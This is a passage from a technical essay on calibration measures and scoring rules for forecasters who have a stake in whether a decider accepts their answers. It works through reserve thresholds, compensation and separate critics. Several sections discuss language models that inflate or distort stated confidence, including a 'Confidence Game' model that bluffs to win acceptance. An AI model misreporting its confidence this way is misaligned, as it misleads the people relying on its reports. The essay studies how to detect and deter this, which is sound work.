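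The first fault is discontinuity, meaning that even a tiny change in a report can flip a decision if it crosses a threshold. Suppose every event has a chance very close to 50%, and each new chance is slightly above those of all earlier successes and slightly below those of all earlier failures. An honest forecaster reports these tiny differences. In hindsight, some threshold lies above the report for every success and below the report for every failure, so a decider using it would have accepted all the failures and rejected all the successes. The forecaster's error then grows in proportion to the number of events, T, whereas reporting 50% every time would have kept it to order √T.

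Hedging, the second fault, doesn't require such a coincidence. Suppose half of all events have a 75% chance of happening and the rest have a 25% chance, and an honest forecaster reports those probabilities. If by chance only 74% of the likelier events happen, a decider with a threshold of 74.5% would have done slightly better by rejecting everything, and this counts as an error. A forecaster who reports 60% and 40% instead avoids the error, because that decider then rejects everything.

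The hedged forecasts also make a decider with a 65% threshold reject events it should accept. U-calibration does not count this loss because no single forecast for all events would have let the decider pick out the good ones. Qiao and Zhao show that hedging can reduce the expected error to almost nothing in cases where an honest forecaster's error keeps growing with T.

They propose a measure that sums (outcome − report) over all reports at or below each possible cutoff, then takes the sum with the largest absolute value. This detects the hedger, whose reports of 40% come true only 25% of the time. When events are independent, combining this measure with random selection of events again keeps honesty within a constant factor of the best strategy.

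For events that depend on earlier ones, Qiao and Zhao prove that a measure must sometimes reward lying if it gives a low error to someone who says 50% for fair coins and also limits the losses of every decider. Their own measure comes close to rewarding honesty if a little random noise affects each true probability, because noise makes coincidences like the one above very unlikely.

### A perfectly truthful measure

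Hartline and colleagues found a measure under which lying never lowers the expected error. It applies when the reporter gives all its reports before seeing any outcome and the outcomes are independent, as when a model answers a fixed set of unrelated questions.

Their averaged two-bin calibration error uses a random cutoff between 0 and 1 to split the reports into those below it and the rest. Each group has a difference, which is the sum of its reports minus its number of right answers. The error for that cutoff is the sum of the two squared differences divided by T², where T is the total number of reports. The measure is the average of this error over all possible cutoffs.

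Suppose an honest reporter gives two answers, one with a 20% chance of being right and one with an 80% chance, and the first turns out wrong and the second right. If the cutoff is between 0.2 and 0.8, each report is in its own group and misses by 0.2, so the squared errors add up to 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. For any other cutoff, both reports are in the same group. They sum to 1 and there is one right answer, so the error is zero. Since 60% of cutoffs separate the reports, the measure is 0.6 × 0.08 / 4 = 0.012.

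The next table averages over all four possible outcomes and compares the result with the ordinary calibration error, which treats each distinct report as its own row:

| Reports | Ordinary calibration error | Averaged two-bin error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 80% (honest) | 0.32 | 0.080 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.16 | 0.080 |
| 60% and 60% | 0.23 | 0.090 |
| 0% and 100% | 0.20 | 0.100 |
| 40% and 60% | 0.44 | 0.084 |

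Under the ordinary measure, the honest reporter would do better by claiming certainty, or even by saying 60% for both, which isn't calibrated. No reports beat honest ones under the new measure.

The reason is that for any group of reports, the expected squared gap is

(sum of reports − sum of true probabilities)² + variance of the number of right answers.

An honest reporter makes the first term zero. The variances of independent outcomes add up to the same total however the reports are grouped, so a reporter can't gain by choosing how to group its reports. Ordinary binned measures divide each group's squared error by the group's size, which rewards a reporter for putting all its reports in one large group, where chance errors tend to average out.

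The proof fails if the outcomes are correlated or the reporter sees some of them before making all the forecasts. No one yet knows whether a perfectly truthful measure of calibration exists for forecasts made one after another.

### The stake remains

In the table, always saying 50% ties with honesty, since two reports of 50% match the average of 20% and 80%. Hartline and colleagues show that honesty is strictly better than any other policy if the cases are a random sample, because the sample's average then varies and a constant report doesn't vary with it. But the advantage is slight. Over 100 cases of the running example, the expected error is 0.0017 if the reporter is honest and 0.0025 if the reporter always says 50%. Doubling the number of cases halves the difference.

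For that extra 0.0008, the reporter gets the decider to accept about 40 more answers. If the reporter values acceptance, a truthful calibration measure will hardly deter it. The measure removes the motive to misreport that the test itself created, but it doesn't reduce the reporter's stake in the decision.

The decider therefore also needs a score that gets worse when the reporter withholds information. The Brier score, where lower is better, does this because it adds a calibration part to a part that measures how mixed the outcomes are among cases with the same report. Foster and Hart (2023) compare two forecasts for six days on which rain alternates with dry weather. Forecasting 100% on the rainy days and 0% on the dry days scores zero on both parts. Forecasting 50% every day also scores zero for calibration, but 0.25 on the second part.

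A fairly good discrimination score doesn't show that a reporter is honest either. With the threshold at 0.4, suppose the reporter says 40% whenever its belief is below 80% and reports its true belief otherwise. Beliefs from 0% to 80% average 40%, so it is perfectly calibrated. Its AUROC is 0.66, well above the 0.5 of a constant report, because it distinguishes its surest answers from the others. But the decider would accept those surest answers anyway. It needs to know which of the others fall below 40%, and it can't tell because they all get the same report.

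The decider can detect this by comparing what it earns from following the reports with what it would earn from its best fixed policy. Here both are 0.10, so the reports gain it nothing. A gain of zero doesn't prove dishonesty, since a reporter that can't tell its good answers from its bad ones would produce the same result.

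## Rules and payments that limit the harm

Checks can reveal that a reporter distorts its confidence, but they don't remove its incentive to do so. To limit the harm, the decider has to change what the reporter gains, change how it uses the reports, or ask someone else. In the running example, the ratio γ/β of the reporter's stake to its payment for accuracy is 0.09. With honest reports, the decider would earn 0.18 more per case than by always deferring, and using a plain threshold of 0.4 loses 0.045 of that gain.

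### Compensation for the stake

Boutilier's remedy is to deduct the reporter's stake from its pay:

payment = proper score − reporter's benefit from the decision taken.

The reporter still receives the benefit, so the deduction cancels it and leaves only the proper score. If the mayor's weather forecaster gets a $50 kickback whenever the mayor rents the hall, the town deducts $50 from his fee each time. The town doesn't have to reveal its decision threshold. It can announce the score, promise to deduct the benefit of whatever decision it makes, and let the forecaster verify the decision afterwards.

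In the running example, the decider would charge the reporter 0.09β for each accepted case, and a reporter who can refuse these terms might do so. Boutilier shows that a reporter is sure to take part only if honest reporting never leaves it worse off than its favourite decision would. The decider can therefore pay 0.09β for each deferred case instead, which affects the reports in the same way. It defers 40% of cases, so this costs an average of 0.036β per case on top of the pay for accuracy. Honest reports save the decider 0.045 per case, so the payments are worthwhile only if β is below 1.25 in the decider's own units. Boutilier suggests choosing experts who have little stake in the decision or whose interests are close to the decider's, or employees who have to give a forecast anyway.

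The decider must also know the size of the stake. If it knows each benefit only to within a range of width δ and always deducts the midpoint, the reporter can gain at most δ by lying. Suppose γ/β is between 0.08 and 0.10 and the decider deducts 0.09β. The remaining stake is then at most 0.01β in either direction, so reporters misstate their confidence by at most 10 points. The decider loses at most 0.005 per case, a ninth of the original loss. Boutilier adds that lies do harm only when they change the decision, so the score needs to punish misreporting severely only near the threshold.

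Cowgill (2026), in *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs*, proves that this remaining error is unavoidable if the payment depends only on the stated belief and the outcome. If reporters with any given belief may have either of two stakes, however close, no such payment makes them all honest unless the decision ignores their reports. For example, a deduction of 0.09β cancels a stake of 0.09β but leaves a reporter with a stake of 0.10β something to gain. If that reporter believes 0.399, it will lie for even a tiny gain. The theorem only rules out perfect honesty, though, and Boutilier's bounds show that a small uncertainty about the stake causes little harm.

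Cowgill proposes eliciting a person's stake in a decision as well as their belief. In his example, a firm gains 1 from expanding a factory if demand is high and loses 1 if demand is low. The division manager knows the chance of high demand and would get a private benefit worth between 0 and 1 from the expansion. Suppose the firm offers to expand on the condition that she pays it 1 if demand is low. She accepts only if her private benefit is at least the chance of low demand. If all combinations of belief and benefit are equally likely, the firm earns 1/3 on average. It would earn only 1/4 if it knew her belief but ignored her benefit.

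Cowgill's results imply that no contract does better under these assumptions. In other cases, the firm may have to pay the manager extra to report both her belief and her stake honestly, which can make a different decision rule more profitable. The contract also works only if the manager can afford to pay.

### A share of the decider's payoff

Another option is to pay the reporter whatever the decider earns from the decision. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) calls this payment the utility score. In the running example, the reporter would get 1 for an accepted answer that is right, 0 for one that is wrong and 0.4 for a deferred case. If acceptance is worth another 0.09 to the reporter, it seeks acceptance whenever its belief p is at least 0.31, because p + 0.09 is then at least 0.4. The decider loses only 0.004 per case.

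Squared error scaled to the same range of payments would result in a loss of 0.045. The results differ because the utility score penalizes lying near the threshold more heavily. A reporter with a belief of 0.3 who overstates it to get an answer accepted loses 0.1 under the utility score, but only 0.01 under squared error. The utility score can also be calculated without knowing the outcomes of deferred cases.

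However, all reports on the same side of the threshold earn the same payment, so the reporter has no reason to state an accurate number. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules* suggests adding a strictly proper score that is too small to change the decision. This requires knowing the minimum amount by which the options' payoffs differ, and no such minimum exists when a belief can be arbitrarily close to 0.4.

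The effect of a money payment also depends on the reporter's attitude to risk. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes how a decider who knows the reporter's utility function can correct for this by paying the sum whose utility equals the proper score. If a person's utility is the square root of the payment, the decider pays the square of the score. If she honestly reports 80%, she gets $0.92 if she is right and $0.13 if she is wrong, instead of the $0.96 and $0.36 that led her to shade her report towards 50%.

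### The reserve report

A decider that can't change the payments can still raise the threshold. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* proposes a reserve report, set where a reporter whose belief is exactly at the original threshold would lose as much by exaggerating as acceptance is worth to it. With squared error, this means solving

(r − 0.4)² = 0.09,

which gives r = 0.7. If the decider accepts only reports of 0.7 or more, reporters who believe between 0.4 and 0.7 find it worthwhile to state 0.7. Those below 0.4 would lose more than acceptance is worth, so they report honestly and the decider defers their cases. Those above 0.7 are honest too. The decider therefore accepts exactly the cases it wants and earns the full 0.18.

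| | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs that reporters exaggerate | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| Confidence they state | 40% | 70% |
| How often they are right | 25% | 55% |
| Calibration error over all reports | 4.5 points | 4.5 points |
| Decider's loss per case | 0.045 | 0 |

The same number of reporters exaggerate by the same amount at both thresholds, so the calibration error is the same. At the higher threshold, the exaggeration is harmless because it comes only from reporters whose answers the decider wants to accept.

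The decider has to keep to the higher threshold, even if a report of 0.6 looks well worth accepting. Once reporters learn that 0.6 is enough, those whose actual confidence is as low as 0.3 will report 0.6.

The reserve doesn't depend on how common each belief is. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* contrasts this with the reserve price in an auction, which depends on how much bidders are likely to value the item. The decider's reserve does depend on the scoring rule. Under the logarithmic score, the same stake gives a reserve of about 0.61, and a decider that used 0.7 instead would lose about 0.005 per case by deferring good answers.

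Other people who read the reports may still be misled. Suppose a second decider, for whom deferral is worth 0.6, takes the reports of 70% at face value. It accepts all of them, although they are right only 55% of the time, and loses 0.02 per case compared with honest reports. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* gives the example of such a reader in a clinician who reads a triage score. The reserve is suitable when the report is used only to decide whether to accept or defer.

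### When the decider misjudges the stake

The reserve is only as good as the decider's estimate of γ/β. The table shows what happens if the decider assumes 0.09 and the true ratio is different:

| True γ/β | Lowest belief accepted with threshold 0.7 | Loss with threshold 0.7 | Loss with threshold 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.045 | 0 |
| 0.0225 | 0.55 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
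| 0.09 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.045 |
| 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.005 | 0.080 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.080 |

Moderate errors in estimating the ratio do little harm. But if the reporter is honest, the reserve loses as much as the plain threshold would lose with the reporter the reserve was designed for. Raising the threshold to 0.7 helps only if the true ratio is more than a quarter of the estimate. A decider that knows only that the ratio is between 0 and 0.16 can choose a threshold of 0.6, which limits the loss to 0.02 for any ratio in that range.

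The decider must also know whether reporters want acceptance or deferral. For reporters who want deferral, the right threshold is 0.1, because those whose confidence is between 0.1 and 0.4 will then understate it to get below the threshold, and those above 0.4 won't. If half of the reporters want acceptance, half want deferral and the decider can't tell them apart, even the best single threshold loses 0.04 per case.

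Stakes of different sizes cause a similar problem, as Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) note in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*. If γ/β is 0.04 in half of the cases and 0.16 in the other half, the ideal thresholds are 0.6 and 0.8. The best single threshold is 0.7, with a loss of 0.005.

If γ/β is above 0.36, no reserve exists, because a reporter at 0.4 would gain by claiming certainty to be accepted. At a ratio of 0.49, a decider that accepts only reports of 100% gets them from everyone who believes 0.3 or more. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* proposes restoring perfect sorting by accepting these reports only some of the time. Here, an acceptance rate of 0.36/0.49, or 73%, makes lying no longer worthwhile for reporters below 0.4. But the decider also turns down 27% of the good cases and earns 0.132, compared with 0.175 if it accepts every report of 100%. Partial acceptance makes sense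 here only if the decider has another reason to keep out every bad case.

### Gradual rules and their minimum steepness

Some organizations can't switch from always deferring to always accepting at a single number. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* shows that a gradual rule can sort just as well. In the running example, the chance of acceptance is zero up to a report of 0.4, then (r − 0.4)²/0.09 up to 0.7, and 1 from there on. With β set to 1, a reporter who states r between 0.4 and 0.7 gets

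−(r − p)² + (r − 0.4)² = 2(p − 0.4)r + a constant.

The reporter's expected payoff rises with the report r if the belief p is above 0.4 and falls if p is below 0.4. Reporters with p above 0.4 therefore raise their reports to 0.7, which secures acceptance, while those with p below 0.4 report honestly. The rule also offers partial chances of acceptance, but no one has a reason to choose one.

Other shapes also work if they are steep enough. To sort perfectly in this example, a rule must at some point raise the chance of acceptance by at least 6.7 percentage points for each percentage point of stated confidence. A straight line that rises from 0% at a report of 0.55 to 100% at 0.7 just meets this requirement. If the line is less steep, reporters whose true confidence is slightly above 0.4 stop short of the report that guarantees acceptance, because exaggerating further would lose them more than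 they would gain.

Allowing a slope slightly below the minimum causes little loss, because the loss grows roughly with the cube of the shortfall. Suppose the rule follows the curve above until it reaches the steepest slope the organization allows, then continues in a straight line. If the allowed slope is 10% below the minimum, the decider loses about 0.00003 per case, and if it is half the minimum, about 0.006. An organization that prefers a gradual rule loses very little, as long as the rule still climbs fairly quickly and ends at the reserve.

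### Whether a trained model has a stable stake

The reserve works only if the reporter adjusts its reports to the threshold. Lovén and colleagues caution that, for a language model, γ/β describes the incentives during training, and that the model need not calculate anything when it states a confidence. Their experiment with 540 configurations confirmed all five of their hypotheses about these incentives. It used best-of-N selection, in which a program draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. This method can show which answers a reward favours, but it doesn't change the model, so it can't establish that training gives a model a lasting γ/β ratio.

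The other evidence isn't encouraging. Prompt wording strongly affected how often the model in the Confidence Game bluffed, and GPT-5 mini responded to a larger credit for abstaining but not to a larger penalty for errors. Neither result suggests that a model trades one reward off against another at a fixed rate.

The reserve can do harm if the decider wrongly assumes that the model adjusts its stated confidence to the threshold. Suppose a model learned in training to state 40% whenever its actual confidence is between 10% and 40%, and does so whatever the threshold. A threshold of 70% then loses 0.045 per case, because the decider defers cases between 40% and 70%, where the model states its confidence honestly. A threshold of 41% would lose almost nothing. If developers later train the model further under the new threshold, it may learn to state 41%, and the decider will need a reserve after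 all.

The decider can find out which situation it faces by moving the threshold on a sample of cases. If the cluster of reports moves too, and the estimate of γ/β is the same at each threshold, a reserve makes sense. If the cluster doesn't move, the decider should use past outcomes to correct the reports instead.

Developers can also choose the ratio. Quadrupling the weight on accuracy lowers γ/β from 0.09 to 0.0225 and the reserve from 0.7 to 0.55. It also reduces the loss from misjudging the ratio. If the true ratio is anywhere from 0.04 to 0.16, a reserve of 0.7 loses at most 0.005. After the change, the same relative uncertainty is a range from 0.01 to 0.04, and a reserve of 0.55 loses at most about 0.001.

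### Randomized acceptance

Compensation by Boutilier's formula and the reserve both depend on someone eventually learning whether a deferred answer was right. If outcomes are known only for accepted answers, the decider can instead accept some low reports at random, using Chen and colleagues' method. Accepting 5% of low reports this way means a loss of 0.004 per case.

The reporter still has its stake in acceptance, so the decider also needs a reserve. Because a low report now has a 5% chance of acceptance, reaching the threshold is worth only 95% as much to the reporter as before. The reserve becomes 0.4 + √(0.95 × 0.09), or about 0.692, and the decider earns 0.176.

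Accepting only 1% of low reports would cut the loss to 0.0008 but make the scores more extreme. A risk-averse reporter would consider a 1% chance of a hundredfold penalty worse than a certain ordinary one, so the weighting may no longer keep its reports honest.

Reporters must also believe that the decider will sometimes accept a case at random, even after a low report. The decider would rather defer in those cases, and if it quietly does so every time, low reports never get a score. A random draw that the reporter can verify would help. Some cases are too dangerous to accept at random, such as an operation that a surgeon expects to fail.

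### Removing the stake

If the agent's stake in being accepted comes from the decider's own payments, the decider can remove it without estimating anything. In the Confidence Game, the agent earns 0.1 whenever the user accepts. If half of the tasks are easy, an honest agent earns 0.05 per task on average. If the user instead paid 0.05 for every task, accepted or not, the average cost would be the same and the agent would have no reason to bluff.

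The flat fee gives the agent no reason to be accurate either. A small payment under a proper scoring rule solves this if the agent already knows its chance of success, because it now has no other incentive to misreport its belief. If the agent has to do research to learn that chance, the payment must be large enough to make the work worthwhile. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* notes that a proper score may make honesty the best policy and still pay too little to justify the research.

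Incentives other than pay are harder to remove. Hertz and colleagues paid some advisers a fixed sum, and these advisers still stated more confidence when the client ignored them.

The decider can weaken an outside stake by collecting reports before anyone knows which ones will be used. Suppose it scores every report but uses only one in ten for a decision, chosen at random afterwards. A lie still lowers the reporter's expected score by the same amount but has only a tenth of the chance of bringing acceptance, so γ/β falls from 0.09 to 0.009. With a plain threshold of 0.4, the loss per decision falls from 0.045 to 0.0045. This suits a decider with many similar questions and few decisions to make. It doesn't work if the decider has to decide every case, because the reporter then knows that every report will be used.

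### A separate reporter

Having a different person or model state the confidence also separates the report from the stake. Lovén and colleagues suggest a critic that judges the answers of the model that proposes the action. Developers reward the critic only for accuracy, not for whether an answer is accepted, so it scores best by reporting its actual confidence, and the decider can keep the threshold at 0.4.

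The critic needs as much information about each case as the acting model has. Suppose it overstates the chance of success by 10 points in half of the cases and understates it by 10 points in the other half. The decider then misjudges 10% of all cases and loses 0.005 per case. With 20-point errors, it misjudges 20% and loses 0.02. With 30-point errors, it loses 0.045, the same as if it asked the interested reporter and accepted the answer. So the critic doesn't need to be very good to improve on a naive threshold, but the reserve is a better choice than a mediocre critic if the stake can be estimated well.

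Separating the critic from the acting model can also fail if the acting model influences the critic, for instance with a persuasive explanation of its answer. Another model or a person who judges afterwards whether the answer was right can be influenced in the same way. Della Penna argues that advice may influence the decision but should not affect the grade that determines the adviser's reward.

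Suppose the grade can change an adviser's pay by $100 and her report can change the probability of a given grade by up to 5 percentage points. By Della Penna's condition, she has no incentive to lie if she expects lying to lose her more than her stake in the decision plus $10 (2 × $100 × 0.05). Of that $10, $5 covers attempts to steer her own grade and $5 covers tailoring her report to a grader's bias.

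Higher pay can outweigh the stake in the decision, but it doesn't solve the grading problem. If the decider doubles the pay, the adviser loses twice as much by lying, but the allowance also doubles, from $10 to $20. A grader the adviser can't influence does reduce the allowance. If an auditor who never sees her report grades a random half of the cases, the allowance falls from $10 to $5.

### Outside estimates and competition

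A decider can also ignore stated confidence and rely on the reporter's record. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of case, and the reporter is right 65% of the time on the first and 35% on the second. Accepting only the first kind earns 0.5 × (0.65 − 0.40) = 0.125. That is more than the 0.10 from accepting everything, but slightly less than the 0.135 from applying a plain threshold to inflated reports, because even distorted reports can contain more information about individual cases than a crude record does.

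The reporter can't change the record by claiming more confidence, but it can influence the record by choosing easier cases. A new version of a model may need a new record. By the Hoeffding bound used earlier, measuring accuracy to within 10 points takes about 184 outcomes for each kind of case. Once the decider stops accepting a kind of case, it needs random audits to notice whether the reporter has improved.

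Asking several reporters provides another outside comparison. If they all have related information and exaggerate to reach the same threshold, their average may look plausible, but the cluster of identical reports won't. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* points out that this comparison helps the decider detect the distortion but gives no reporter a reason to stop exaggerating. To deter reporters, detection must have consequences, such as the loss of future work.

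An adviser paid for accuracy has a motive to steer the decider towards predictable results. Della Penna cites work by Hudson (2024) showing that zero-sum competition can remove this motive under certain conditions. If each of two advisers earns her own score minus her rival's, a more predictable action that raises both scores equally doesn't change what either earns. Competition doesn't offset a private benefit from acceptance, however. Boutilier finds that a market of experts with such benefits seems to need a subsidy that grows in proportion to their number, because each expert who changes the forecast may also overturn a decision that the previous one wanted.

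Competition for the decider's attention can even increase overconfidence, as it did in Radzevick and Moore's experiment. The decider should therefore choose between reporters by their results rather than by how confident they sound.

The next table compares the remedies, assuming that the decider's information is correct. Payoffs are per case above always deferring, before any payments to the reporter:

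| Remedy | What the decider must know or control | Payoff | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, threshold 0.4 | Its own payoffs | 0.135 | Reporters with bad cases inflate |
| Compensation | The size of the stake, and the reporter's pay | 0.18 | The stake is private or too expensive to offset |
| Reserve report of 0.7 | γ/β and the scoring rule | 0.18 | Stakes vary or are very large, or the reporter doesn't react to the threshold |
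| Random acceptance of 5% of low reports, with a reserve of 0.692 | γ/β, and a random draw that reporters trust | 0.176 | Trying a bad case is dangerous, or reporters dislike risk |
| Removing the stake | Where the stake comes from | 0.18 | The stake comes from outside the decider's control |
| Outside estimate, with a record of 65% and 35% | Past outcomes for each kind of case | 0.125 | Cases of the same kind differ widely, or the reporter changes |
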